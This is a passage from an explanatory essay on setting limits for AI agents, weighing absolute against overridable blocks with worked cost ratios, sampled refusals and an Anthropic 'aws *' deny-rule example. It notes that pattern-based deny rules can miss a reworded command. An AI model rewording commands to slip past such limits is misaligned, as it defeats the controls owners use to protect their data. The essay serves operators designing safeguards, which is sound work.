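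This reply is weaker when nobody is there. Nuro, a company that Anthropic names as a customer, runs research agents overnight for staff to review the results in the morning. A mistaken block at 11 p.m. could waste the whole night. The rule can account for such cases because *B* is an average. If one block in 1,000 cost a company $1 million, it would add $1,000 to *B*. For the production database, that would reduce *H* ÷ *B* from 1,000 to about 48, which is still far above 1.3. The answer could change for a company where half the attempted deletions were emergencies.

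An administrator can also lift a limit in advance for a particular job, such as moving a database to a new server. The exception needs an end date, or it will become another outdated rule.

Anthropic similarly says that absolute rules make a model's behavior more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore trains Claude to follow such rules only for some especially high-stakes behaviors and relies on Claude's judgment for the rest.

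Badly drawn categories are a more serious problem. A deny rule for `aws *`, an example that Anthropic gives, would stop an agent from deleting files in Amazon's cloud, but also from listing them. Deny rules can also miss a reworded command, so a company could easily write a rule that blocks mostly harmless commands and still misses dangerous ones. If a person can override the limit, they can at least let the harmless commands through on the spot.

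An absolute limit is best defined by what an action can reach rather than how the command looks. A database account without permission to delete blocks every deletion, however the agent words it, and still lets the agent read. A sandbox that blocks unlisted network addresses works the same way. Where this isn't possible, the owner can start with an overridable limit, have someone check a sample of the actions that trigger it, and make it absolute if few of them are legitimate.

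Even a small sample can be enough to decide whether a limit should be absolute. With only 20 refusals reviewed in Cincinnati, the true share of legitimate ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 50%. With *r* at 13.6% and *e* at 10%, the break-even value of *H* is then between 0.13 and 1.3 times *B*. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a mistaken block, the absolute limit is the better choice across that whole range.

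For the production database, the owner should start with an absolute limit, because the first wrong approval under an overridable one could destroy the data that the trial period was supposed to protect. The recorded refusals can serve as the sample, since someone can ask the developer the next day whether each blocked command should have run.
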